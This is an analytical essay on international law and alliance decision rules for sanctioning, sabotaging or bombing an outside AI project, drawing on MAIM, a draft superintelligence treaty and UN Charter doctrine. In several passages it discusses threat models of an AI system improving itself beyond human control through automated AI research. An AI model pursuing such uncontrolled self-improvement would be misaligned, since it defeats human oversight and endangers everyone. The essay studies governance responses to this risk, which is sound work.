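# Who Must Consent Before an Alliance Acts Against an Outside AI Project

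## The decision to act against an outside AI project

Several proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would have states build it in a joint project with shared decisions, or form an alliance to hold back everyone else. Such a group needs a rule for dealing with an outside project, run by a non-member state or company, that seems close to a dangerous capability. The members could sanction, sabotage or bomb it, and the dispute is over whose agreement they need first. No such joint project exists yet. Few authors have addressed the question of consent for AI, so much of the evidence comes from nuclear history, the law on the use of force and voting theory.

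Suppose five states, A to E, run a joint project. Member A, which has the best intelligence service, tells the others that an outside project in a sixth state is about three weeks from finishing an AI system that can do AI research without human help. A fears that such a system would improve itself faster than anyone could control. B has the cyber units and the bombers. C has an air base within reach of the outside project's main data centre. D trades heavily with the sixth state and expects to suffer first if that state retaliates. E is small and contributes little beyond its vote. A wants an answer within days and will not name the informant behind part of its report, so the other four have to decide partly on trust.

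Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a rival's powerful AI endangers other states whether the rival loses control of it or keeps control and uses it to dominate everyone else. The five governments may weigh those two dangers differently. D, which is on good terms with the sixth state, may fear a loss of control but hardly fear domination, and that alone could put D and A on opposite sides of a vote.

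### Sanctions, sabotage and strikes

Sanctions cut a project or its host state off from trade, money, equipment or travel. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to halt work on AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, with means of pressure that include export controls on AI chips, economic sanctions and visa bans. Governments impose sanctions openly, because the target has to know what would end them, and can lift them as quickly as they imposed them. Targets usually retaliate with sanctions of their own, which is why D worries about its exports. The trouble with sanctions in the five-member case is time, since a project three weeks from finishing already has its chips.

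Hendrycks and colleagues set out a ladder of sabotage that runs from espionage through covert interference with training (the long computation that produces an AI system) to open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, bombing, and wider hostilities. The covert actions depend on the target being unsure whether it was attacked. Training results are unpredictable even without interference, so a disappointing run need not look like sabotage. A project that keeps clean copies of its work can restart after an outage, but nobody can undo the theft of a finished model. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, as writing that cyber sabotage "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". That is a forecast of how another government would react, and for the most covert operations it also depends on nobody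 finding out.

A strike destroys buildings and machines with missiles, bombs or drones, and may kill the people who work there. The attacker may deny responsibility but cannot hide that the strike happened. Stokes lists it last, as the most dangerous option and the most likely to escalate. According to *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, drones hit three Amazon Web Services data centres in the Gulf on 1 March 2026, the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, attributes the attacks to Iran and calls them likely war crimes. A war was already under way, so we can learn little from the episode about how a state at peace would respond to a first bomb. But the five could lose data centres in the same way. Their joint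 project presumably owns or rents several, and companies build them as commercial sites, often the size of a small town, with no defence against military attack.

Who can consent depends on the type of action. Five parliaments can debate a sanction, but debating a covert operation would expose it and end it, so any consent to sabotage has to come from a few people meeting in private.

### Four meanings of consent

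When governments say that their allies "consented" to an operation, they may mean any of four things. Suppose the group in the five-member case chooses a strike. E authorizes it by casting a vote that counts, under the project's rules, toward permission given in advance. B takes part by sending its crews to fly the mission. C provides support by opening its air base and airspace, and A does so by handing over its intelligence; B could not act without both. D acquiesces by sitting through the meeting without objecting, and later tells the sixth state, truthfully, that it never approved.

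A member can do one of these without the others. E authorizes the strike without risking any aircraft. C might vote against the strike and still honour an old basing agreement. It might also vote for the strike and then close the runway, which would give it a practical veto outside the voting rules. Lending also carries legal risk, because the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes letting another state use one's territory to attack a third. Acquiescence is the hardest to interpret, since D may have kept silent out of agreement, fear or a wish to be able to deny everything.

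The United Nations Charter separates the decision to act from some of the consents needed to carry it out. Under Article 27, the Security Council votes on whether to act. Article 43 leaves troops, facilities and rights of passage to separate agreements, which each state ratifies by its own constitutional process. Under Article 44, the Council must invite a state that has no seat on it to join in decisions about the use of that state's own forces. States never concluded the Article 43 agreements, so the arrangement has never been used, but a joint project could copy the distinction.

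### The ban on force

Article 2(4) of the Charter obliges member states to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against any state's territory or independence. Bombing a private company's data centre falls under this rule because the building stands on some state's territory. That state may not be the one behind the outside project, since, as UNIDIR points out, computing capacity can sit in neutral countries far from whoever uses it. The rule also covers threats, which matters for any scheme that relies on deterrence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), for instance, describes a regime in which states keep their own AI work modest because rivals threaten to interfere. A threat to bomb would immediately raise the Article 2(4) question, but a threat of covert interference might not.

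*Attacking Big Data* (Lieber Institute, 2024), by the American legal scholars Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, lists three exceptions to the UN Charter's ban on force: the affected state consents, the Security Council authorizes force under Chapter VII of the Charter, or a state defends itself against an actual or imminent armed attack. An alliance vote is not an exception, so a strike backed by all five members would be as unlawful as one launched by A alone, unless one of the three also applied.

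A would invoke the exception for self-defence. Article 51, at the end of the United Nations' *Chapter VII*, preserves the right of "individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs" against a member, until the Council has taken the necessary measures. States must immediately report what they have done. Collective self-defence lets B and C help A once somebody attacks A, but a worry that five states share is not an attack on any of them. The United Nations legal office has recorded long-standing disagreement among governments about the nature, scope and limits of the right. Some lawyers take "if an armed attack occurs" literally, while others hold that an older customary right survived the Charter and lets a state act against an imminent attack.

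The classic statement of that older right came out of a dispute over the steamboat *Caroline*. In December 1837, during a rebellion in Upper Canada, American sympathizers were using the boat to supply rebels on an island in the Niagara River. Canadian militiamen crossed the border at night, drove off the crew, set the boat on fire and sent it toward the falls. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, later demanded that Britain show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers call this the Caroline test, and the Nuremberg Tribunal reaffirmed it after the Second World War.

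The test distinguishes preemptive from preventive action, terms that writers on AI often use interchangeably. Strictly, preemptive action responds to an attack that is about to happen, while preventive action responds to a threat expected later. Hendrycks and colleagues write of "preventive sabotage" in their abstract and "preemptive attacks" further on, referring to the same kind of project. Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor, which the Security Council condemned, was preventive. So was the doctrine that the US government announced in 2002, when it claimed a right to act against threats before they had fully formed.

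An AI project still in training fits the Caroline test badly. Nobody has launched an attack, and possibly nobody intends to. If the danger is that the outsider will lose control of its system, the developer is reckless but not an attacker in the ordinary sense. Three weeks leaves time to negotiate, demand an inspection or threaten sanctions, so the five have a choice of means, even if they think the alternatives are poor. Because they also have time to hold a vote, they will struggle to claim that they had no moment for deliberation. Corn and Jensen, writing about the United States and China, conclude that AI development is "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent armed attack.

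A can reply that some lawyers would call a threat imminent when the last good chance to stop it is about to pass. That chance may well pass when training ends, since the outsider could then copy the system and hide the copies. But even this looser test requires an attack that somebody intends to carry out, and a report on the progress of a training run does not show that anyone intends one. The sixth state could also make the same argument against the five, since their joint project is building powerful AI too.

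### Where sanctions and cyber operations stand

The ban on force does not cover sanctions. Article 41 of the Charter lists the interruption of economic relations among the "measures not involving the use of armed force" that the Security Council may order. The article concerns the Council's powers, but its classification of sanctions is clear enough. States also routinely restrict trade on their own authority, subject to the trade treaties they have signed.

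Covert cyber operations are much harder to classify. Corn and Jensen think that the great majority, including operations that corrupt an AI project's training data, do not amount to force. Many lawyers believe that Stuxnet, the malware aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment, did, but no state has said so. Operations short of force are still subject to a second rule, the ban on intervention, which forbids one state to coerce another in matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen judge coercion by the intended outcome, so corrupting data to dictate a state's actions may qualify. They expect that carefully designed operations could avoid breaking either rule. But they are discussing operations that impede a competitor's progress, while the five want to stop a project outright, which looks much more like dictating what a state may do.

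Little of this has been settled since. Commenting on cyberattacks disclosed by authorities in the United Arab Emirates, The National (2026) described state-sponsored operations as a legal grey area, with no clear rule on when they count as force. The uncertainty also limits how the victim can respond. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force amount to an armed attack, so the sixth state might have no right to bomb the five if it discovered minor sabotage, though they could not count on it to respect that limit.

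### What companies may do

Private firms run many of the leading AI projects, so a joint project may well give some of them seats and votes. A chip maker or cloud provider can refuse to sell to the outsider, close the outsider's accounts or withhold its own models, within the limits of its contracts and competition law. This is in effect a private sanction that a board of directors can approve.

No company has the authority to commit sabotage or use force. The UN Charter's rules on force bind states, and the right of self-defence in Article 51 belongs to states. A firm that attacks an outsider's computers commits an ordinary crime in most countries. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, exempts the authorized work of law-enforcement and intelligence agencies but not firms that hack back. So if the project's rules gave a company a vote on sabotage, the company's consent could not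 make the operation lawful. If a government directs the company's engineers to carry out the sabotage, the government is responsible for it under international law and must find the legal authority for it elsewhere.

### Six views on who decides

A's request to the other members can meet with six different answers:

- Each threatened state decides for itself, so A needs nobody's permission; this is the assumption behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.
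- Any member may act at once, and must then justify what it did to the other four.
- Only the UN Security Council may authorize such action, and no vote among the five can stand in for it.
- All five must consent, so that D or E alone can block the action with a veto.
- A majority may decide, or a qualified majority (a fixed share above one half, such as two thirds), or a small committee that the members have appointed beforehand.
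- Nobody should authorize sabotage or strikes against an outside project, however alarming A's report may be.

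## The view that each threatened state decides for itself

On this view, A may act on its informant's report without asking the other four, because its survival may be at stake and governments do not let anyone else make such decisions. MAIM is the best-developed version. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang offer it partly as a forecast, since they think it already describes the leading AI powers' position, and partly as advice on keeping that position from ending in war.

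### Why a rival's project threatens everyone

The danger begins with what the paper calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the paper's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that the first country to achieve this could expand its research effort so quickly that a lead of a few months became a gap nobody could close. If it kept control of the result, it could design and field new weapons faster than others could find defences, and might even be able to disable their nuclear forces. A promise to use the system peacefully would not help much. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that Russia would take no comfort in one from Washington.

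If the country lost control of a recursion, its allies would be in danger along with its enemies. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that even allies would have good reason to be gravely concerned. This is a problem for the five members, who are building powerful AI together. If fear of a recursion entitles a state to sabotage a rival's work, it also seems to entitle D to sabotage the joint project it belongs to.

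There is more reason to doubt the fear of domination than the fear of lost control. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives reasons to expect that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. Governments can disconnect their nuclear command systems from outside networks, and an attempt to disable every launcher at once would probably leave dozens of warheads available for retaliation. If A has nuclear weapons, it therefore has less to fear from a dominant rival than E, which has neither nuclear weapons nor any other means of striking anyone.

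### What the MAIM papers leave unsaid

Hendrycks and colleagues know that frightened governments with sabotage plans could start a war by accident, and most of their practical advice is meant to prevent that. They advise rivals to tell one another how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a general war. They also advise building large data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people, and opening them to inspection, so that outsiders can tell a dangerous project from a company running chatbots. The threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade governments to let the inspectors in.

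Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid protecting their AI projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. The scheme relies on each side's projects staying vulnerable, though this is odd by ordinary military standards. A data centre under a mountain, for example, would take away other states' means of stopping the work inside it.

The actors in both papers are "states" and "rivals", and neither paper sets out a procedure for allies to consult or vote before one of them attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja write that the more minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties and that deterrence can begin with what nations can do unilaterally. They do recommend multilateral talks on red lines (the developments that would provoke sabotage), but those talks could settle where the lines are without settling who may respond when a rival crosses one. MAIM therefore allows a state to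 consult its allies first but does not require it to.

### The case for deciding alone

The obvious argument for this view is speed. A wants an answer within days, and a group of five can move only as fast as its slowest cabinet. A single state may also have done most of the preparation already. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that spying on rivals and preparing to disrupt their technology is the ordinary work of intelligence services and cyber commands, so the operation may need only one leader's approval.

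Each additional government that reads the report makes it more likely that someone will expose the informant. A leak would also warn the outside project, which could copy its work to another site or fix the weakness that a cyber operation was going to use. A could share only a summary, but then it would be asking the others to vote for an attack based on that alone.

The third argument, which may be the best, is that the threat is harder for the sixth state to remove when members decide separately. If the five cannot act without D's vote, the sixth state can offer D a trade agreement or threaten to cancel an existing one, which is much easier than guarding its data centres. If each member can act on its own authority, the sixth state would have to win over every member able to reach the project. NATO's leaders made a similar point about nuclear weapons at their 2016 summit in Warsaw, when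 they said that the separate decision-making centres in Britain and France helped deterrence by complicating an adversary's calculations.

A could also invoke self-defence, which needs no allied vote, though an unfinished training run probably fails the legal test.

One objection to this view is that in practice a few officials decide for the state, and they may disagree. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes simulated crisis meetings in which participants playing US officials recommended different responses to the same crisis. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Recommendations also varied with how much time participants thought was left. If A decides alone, its four partners depend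 on which of these outlooks prevails in A's cabinet at the time.

### What CNAS asks Washington to prepare

The closest thing to official planning along these lines comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, one of whose founders later became White House coordinator for Asia policy. Its paper *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026, covers how the United States or China might gain or lose power as artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches human reasoning in all areas) arrives. The lead author, Stokes, is deputy director of CNAS's Indo-Pacific programme.

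One of the nine recommendations is an exercise in which the US government would think through intervention against a rival's AGI project. Explaining its purpose at an online event, Stokes said that agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should examine scenarios in which Washington might want to disrupt Chinese efforts, according to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, which relays the South China Morning Post. He said they should begin by assessing what intelligence would justify increasingly aggressive measures. That is a sensible first step, because in the five-member case A has a report but has never settled how good a report has to be to justify acting.

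Press accounts made the document sound more warlike than it is. TechRadar put the bombing of Chinese data centres in its headline, although Stokes ranks it last, after sabotage by physical infiltration or cyberattack. TechRadar also reported that he suggests AGI is inevitable, whereas CNAS only assumes its arrival for the analysis. In China, *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, called talk of force against civilian infrastructure indistinguishable from terrorism and pointed out that both countries have nuclear weapons. Beijing has no reason to read the proposal charitably, and a government targeted by such planning may well respond to the headline.

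CNAS names only the United States in its recommended exercise. It mentions allies elsewhere, under diplomatic channels, but does not make their agreement a condition of acting. In practice, the United States might still need that agreement. Under notes the two countries exchanged in 1960, the United States must consult Japan before launching combat operations from bases there, unless it is defending Japan itself. An exercise that left allies out could therefore produce a plan that depends on a runway in another country, the position C holds in the five-member case.

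### Several states, each with its own threshold

In a multi-sovereign version of deterrence, several states would each declare in advance, on their own authority, which development would lead them to intervene. They would not then hold a joint vote. State A might name fully automated AI research as its threshold, State B a certain quantity of computing power in one place, and State C any refusal of inspection. This extends Hendrycks and Khoja's advice that states should signal the situations in which they would threaten more severe sabotage.

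This view has advantages if each state declares its threshold for acting in advance. The outside project would know what it was risking, and could not make itself safe by winning over one member of an alliance. Allies would learn of one another's intentions before a crisis, when ally D could tell ally B that its threshold was reckless and perhaps get it changed. But a chance to object is much less than authorization. If D hears B's declaration and does not object, D has only acquiesced, though B may later treat the silence as authorization.

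The most easily alarmed state ends up setting the policy. If an outsider crosses B's threshold but not A's or C's, B attacks anyway, and the other members live with the consequences. The comparison with Britain and France fails here because their nuclear weapons mainly deter an attack, so a second decision centre creates no new occasion to fire as long as nobody attacks. AI thresholds are triggered by research, which many countries carry out all the time, and each new declaration can add another way for that research to end in sabotage. The sixth state can also publish a threshold aimed at the joint project.

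States also have to act on the thresholds they declare. If the outsider crosses B's threshold and B does nothing, every other declaration becomes less credible, and B will know this when it decides whether to act.

### Would the threat deter anyone?

A threat that no partner can block is useful only if it changes what the outsider does. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues, doubts that MAIM's threats would do so. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in which he speaks only for himself, he lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. The rival must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the red line, and the deterring state must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. That state must have both the means and the will to carry out its threat, and the rival must believe in both. The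 threatened loss must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival must be responsive to losses and gains.

Abecassis thinks the red line is a weakness of MAIM. AI takes over research work gradually, so there may be no day on which a rival clearly crosses from acceptable use to a recursion, and a recursion might then run too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. Developers cannot reliably predict what their own next model will do, and a foreign intelligence service is in a worse position to predict it. He also thinks the argument about inspections is circular. Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but a state can hardly make that threat over a line that it cannot monitor without them.

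Abecassis's other main doubt is whether sabotage would do enough harm to deter a rival. It would probably only delay a project that keeps saved copies of its work. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both kept going at a slower pace, though he admits that the sample is limited. A government that believes it is competing for permanent dominance would see a delay as a minor setback. The deterring state would then have to threaten things that have nothing to do with AI, which Abecassis thinks is much more likely to escalate out of control. He would put the red line far earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres, where outsiders could see a violation while there was still time to respond.

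Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have a recursion taking months to years to produce superintelligence, which leaves plenty of time to disrupt it. They also say a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. As for cost, they think sabotage can be useful without stopping a project. Threatening to sabotage the riskiest methods gives a rival a reason to choose safer ones. Protecting itself against attack would use up a rival's money and staff, and doing so while refusing all talks would reveal its intentions.

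The point about costs is fair, and it lowers the standard that sabotage has to meet. The power grid is a weaker example. A government that blacks out a country knows it is attacking, wherever the exact line is, but a laboratory can hand its research over to machines gradually without any step feeling like aggression.

The disagreement over timing matters for consent because the reply to Abecassis removes much of the argument from speed. If a recursion needs months, A has time to bring its evidence to the other four. If it needs days or weeks, as Abecassis thinks possible, A has to hurry, but it may not detect that a rival has crossed the line until too late. A could answer that its real deadline is the end of training. That would justify a fast vote in the five-member case, but it would justify acting without a vote only if the group could not decide within three weeks.

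### Can a rival deter the sabotage itself?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney start from the comparison with nuclear deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues draw. They name seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is an unmistakable line to cross, the victim can see it coming, and the victim knows who launched it. The victim's weapons will very probably survive, and its retaliation will very probably get through. The weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney judge that MAIM plainly lacks four of these features: the clear line, the visibility, the attribution and the shared understanding. They are unsure about the other three.

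Wildeford and Delaney's more damaging objection is that a threat of retaliation could deter the saboteur. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to major non-nuclear attacks, which they take to include a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader considering sabotage of an American project would have to weigh possible nuclear war against possible future American domination, and might well accept the second. Washington could encourage that choice by promising massive retaliation and protecting its data centres, the opposite of what MAIM recommends. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without firm agreement on red lines. They also note that most governments regard training an AI system as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable, which is almost the reverse of what MAIM would need.

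Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the comparison with nuclear deterrence judges MAIM by the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on disrupting a project before it is finished, much as the United States has acted against Iran's nuclear programme, so it needs no guaranteed second strike. It also does not depend on attribution, because a developer who expects sabotage has reason to be cautious even if no one could later identify the saboteur. They expect norms to change as officials come to understand what superintelligence would mean. They also object that critics blame MAIM for dangers of the AI race itself, in which frightened states with no agreed escalation ladder would probably lash out earlier.

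That deals with several of the seven features, but it leaves the objection about deterring the saboteur largely unanswered. The retaliation in that objection comes from the victim of sabotage, which could still retaliate even if MAIM does not rely on retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja can reply that a state facing total domination would accept the risk, and they do suggest that a country such as Russia, with a weak AI programme of its own, might prefer outright preventive war. This is possible, but it is a guess about how leaders would behave in a situation none has yet faced. The example of Iran does not help much, since Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

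### One member strikes and five face retaliation

In the five-member case, acting alone is not simple, because A has the intelligence and B has the bombers and the cyber units. Suppose B hears A's report at the meeting, decides the others will talk for too long, and that night fires missiles from its own territory at the outside project's main data centre. C has not opened its base, and D and E learn of the attack from the news.

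The sixth state must now decide whom to blame, knowing only that a member of a rival AI project has destroyed the sixth state's own project. The other four members truthfully say that they knew of no such plan, but they would say the same if they had approved it, so their denial is weak evidence. Their position could be worse if B had used covert sabotage, because B would also deny involvement and any of the five might have done it. Hendrycks and Khoja may be right that MAIM works without attribution, but an innocent partner would then come under suspicion and have no way to clear itself.

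The sixth state could also retaliate against states other than B. If it wants to catch up, its natural target is the joint project's data centres, some of which may be in C or E. D's exports are the easiest target to hit without starting a larger war.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters for the decision rule. Suppose B values the removal of the threat at 15, the other four value it at 6 each, and each of the five would lose 10 from retaliation. B comes out 5 ahead, so it has a reason to strike, but the group as a whole gains 39 and loses 50. B's choice is rational given its own interests, even though its partners bear 40 of the 50 in losses. Political scientists call the risk B's partners face entrapment, meaning that an ally's choices could pull a state into a conflict it did not want.

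Leaving the decision to each state can also produce too little action. Suppose the sixth state could be certain that B had struck and would retaliate only against B, causing it a loss of 20. B would then hold back, even though a strike would leave the five members better off by 19 in total. Each member would hope that another would strike and take the punishment. Whether there is too much action or too little therefore depends on where the retaliation falls. In a joint project with shared data centres and staff, it is likely to fall on more than one member.

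If the project's founding treaty also obliged members to defend one another, B could start a war with one order and then call on the other four to help fight it. They could refuse on the ground that B had provoked the attack, but by then missiles would be hitting data centres they part-owned.

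## The view that members act first and are reviewed afterwards

Under this rule B could still order its strike the same night, but it would owe the other four an explanation afterwards, and they could penalize it if the explanation was poor. The aim is to keep national decisions fast while giving B's partners some protection against rash ones. The most detailed version for AI is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, which permits sabotage, seizure and bombing under the term "Protective Actions".

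### From a magazine article to a draft treaty

The idea became widely known through Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), which TIME magazine published that March. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute behind the draft treaty, wanted governments to agree immediately to shut down all large training runs, with no exceptions for their own armies. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, governments should fear a war less than a breach of the ban and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He did not explain whose intelligence would count or which government would order the strike.

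A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Yudkowsky's proposal went well beyond an enforceable treaty, because he proposed attacking countries whether or not they had signed. That description is accurate, and the draft treaty has the same difficulty.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued for a ban at greater length in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's website carries a preliminary version of the treaty, MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose authors admit that they are not well versed in international law. Members of Congress and others had been asking MIRI for concrete proposals. In their November version, Scher and colleagues kept the provisions on force almost unchanged but made a very different body responsible for reviewing the use of force.

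### What the draft lets a party do

Each state that joins promises under Article I not to develop superintelligence. It also promises to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures by other parties to stop such work in states that stay out. So no party has to join a strike, but it is unclear whether a party in C's position would be impeding one by closing its runway.

Article III sets up an Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China, and a technical body that monitors chips and training. Council decisions need consensus, and each country can also veto the technical body's decisions. The Council may invite other parties to its debates and show them secret information, but they have no vote. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by saying it reflects who holds power over AI and arguing that a small Council can change the rules quickly.

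Complaints between parties go through Article XI. A state that receives one must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the complaining state can go to the Council, which can order closer monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. The Council can also call an inspection, and the suspect state must then admit inspectors within 24 hours. All this could take about a week, well within A's three weeks. But the draft sets no deadline for the Council's own decisions, and a state outside the treaty has no duty to respond.

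Article XII does not require parties to wait for a ruling before using force, though Scher and colleagues hope they will. Any party may take necessary and proportionate Protective Actions on credible evidence that a state or other actor, inside or outside the treaty, is working toward superintelligence in breach of the draft's limits or is about to. The party should first try sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". A would certainly claim that three weeks counted as time-sensitive.

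The acting party must limit harm to civilians where practical and stop once the threat is gone, and it may not use the action to take territory or change a government. It must publish a statement giving its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping. The other parties promise not to treat a measured action as a provocation or respond with reprisals or sanctions. The Council then reviews the action and can impose the penalties in Article XI if it finds the action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted.

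The duty to publish works poorly for covert sabotage. The statement is due at the start "or as soon as security permits", so on a literal reading a saboteur could stay silent for years. Nobody can review an operation they have not heard of, so in practice the review would mostly cover strikes. For strikes, a public statement has some value even if there is no penalty for failing to make one. In the *Nicaragua* case, the International Court of Justice treated a state's failure to report its use of force as a possible sign that it did not believe its own claim of self-defence.

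### Why the authors wrote it down

Scher and colleagues concede that a treaty could leave all this implicit, as similar agreements often do. They spell it out because they think the ban would depend on the fear of attack, and a threat deters better when everyone knows what would trigger it. They are thinking partly of governments that wrongly expect superintelligence to benefit them. A written article can also include limits that an unspoken threat would lack, such as the prohibition on annexing territory.

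According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), governments that understood the danger might attack anyway, and the draft tries to prevent such wars by offering inspections, a way to settle disputes and an orderly exit. If so, the draft should be compared with the case of B in the last section, which attacked alone and explained nothing. This is a reasonable defence, but written permission also makes attacking less risky, because a government that might have hesitated for fear of its partners' sanctions would now have their promise not to impose any. How much the draft restrains anyone therefore depends on the review.

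Advance consent by treaty has one clear advantage over a vote on each operation, because parliaments can openly debate a treaty that permits covert operations but cannot debate each one. D's legislators could vote for Article XII knowing what it allowed. But they would be agreeing to a category of action, perhaps years before anyone knew the target, and some might be appalled by its first use.

### Who decides that the evidence is credible

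The draft names no judge, but it can be read as leaving the decision to act to the acting party, because Article XII gives the right to act to "a State Party" and brings in the Council only afterwards. Under such a rule, A could act without first convincing anyone else.

The draft also reduces what A would have to show. Under Article II, anyone who trains an AI system above the agreed limits without the technical body's permission is assumed to be trying to build superintelligence. The main limit is 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the calculations used in training. Scher and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times that many. By then, according to MIRI, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the limit.

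The limit is deliberately low because nobody can predict the size at which a model becomes dangerous. It also draws the red line early, as Abecassis, who co-wrote the paper, recommends in his MIRI essay on MAIM. But an ordinary commercial project in a non-party state would then count as an attempt at superintelligence. Its owners could not apply for permission, because Article I allows only parties to do supervised work of this kind. The main protection left would be the requirement that force be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker is also the first to judge whether its force meets that requirement.

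The head of the technical body may also tighten the limits immediately if delay would be a security risk, and the change lasts thirty days before the Council has to approve it. Read literally, this means that a project within the limits on Monday could be a permitted target on Tuesday without any government having voted.

Parties would not all see the same evidence. Article X requires the technical body to pass everything it collects, unfiltered, to the United States and China, and gives no other party a right to the same data. E would have to rely on its own spies, any whistleblowers, and whatever a larger power chose to show it.

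Under Article X, the technical body has a division for collecting intelligence that must protect its sources. A, which will not name its informant, could send the report there, and the staff could compare it with what other governments had found. The draft does not require A to do this before a strike. It could require a party to deposit its evidence with the division before acting, even if only an hour before. This would take almost no time, and it would prevent A from embellishing its account later.

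The draft also does not settle what happens after an honest mistake. If A's informant was wrong and the data centre was forecasting the weather, the strike was unnecessary in hindsight, but it may have looked necessary given what A knew that night. Article XII does not specify which standard the Council should use, so whether a careful government faces sanctions for bombing the wrong building could depend on the Council's choice.

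### Can a Council member block a finding against itself?

A member that acts first can probably block a later finding against itself. Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions and does not define the word, but a finding that leads to penalties looks like one. MIRI describes the Council as working by unanimous consensus and mentions no exception for reviews. No clause requires an accused member to abstain. On this reading, the United States could bomb a data centre, take part in the review of the bombing, and veto a finding that it had done wrong.

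A lawyer could argue that reviews are not proactive, because Article XII requires one after every action. The draft would then have no voting rule for reviews. The main difficulty, though, is the Council's size. With only two members, a majority is both of them, so the missing rule would hardly matter. If the accused member had to abstain, its main rival would be the only judge, and neither Washington nor Beijing would sign a treaty with that rule.

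The preliminary draft did not have this problem. In it, MIRI proposed a Council of fifteen, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected by region. The Council would take most decisions by majority, so if all fifteen voted, eight could condemn an American strike even if the United States objected. It would also have to report each review to a conference of all the parties.

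Scher and colleagues gave this up for a body that the two leading AI powers might join. They observe that powerful states will join only if the terms suit their security and economic interests, which is hard to dispute. But the consensus rule lets the two governments most capable of a strike block any finding against themselves. Adding members later would not help, because each new member could also block findings against itself and its friends.

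In the last section's example, B gained 5 from a strike that left the group as a whole 11 worse off. To deter B, the expected penalty must be greater than 5. If B thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that its partners will ever agree on a penalty, the penalty must be greater than 25, which is more than the 15 that B gains from removing the threat. If B can block the finding, no penalty is large enough to deter it.

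A joint project of five equal members could do better than the draft, because the other four could judge B by majority vote, with B abstaining. But they would still need B's bombers and cyber units for the next emergency, so they might be reluctant to punish it severely.

### States that never signed

A treaty can largely rely on its members' advance consent to justify using force against them. By joining, a state accepts that the others may attack its data centres if it breaks the rules, and consent is one of the recognized exceptions to the ban on force.

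The 1960 Treaty of Guarantee is a precedent, though not an encouraging one. Under it, newly independent Cyprus accepted that Britain, Greece and Turkey would consult if anyone breached its constitutional settlement. If they could not act together, each could take action alone, with the sole aim of restoring that settlement. Turkey invoked the clause in July 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek junta, and landed troops that have never left. Lawyers still dispute whether "action" included force. Article XII contains a similar promise of a limited aim, which did not end the operation in Cyprus.

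A state that never joined has given no such consent. Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state unless that state agrees. The sixth state would keep its protection against force under the UN Charter no matter how many others signed.

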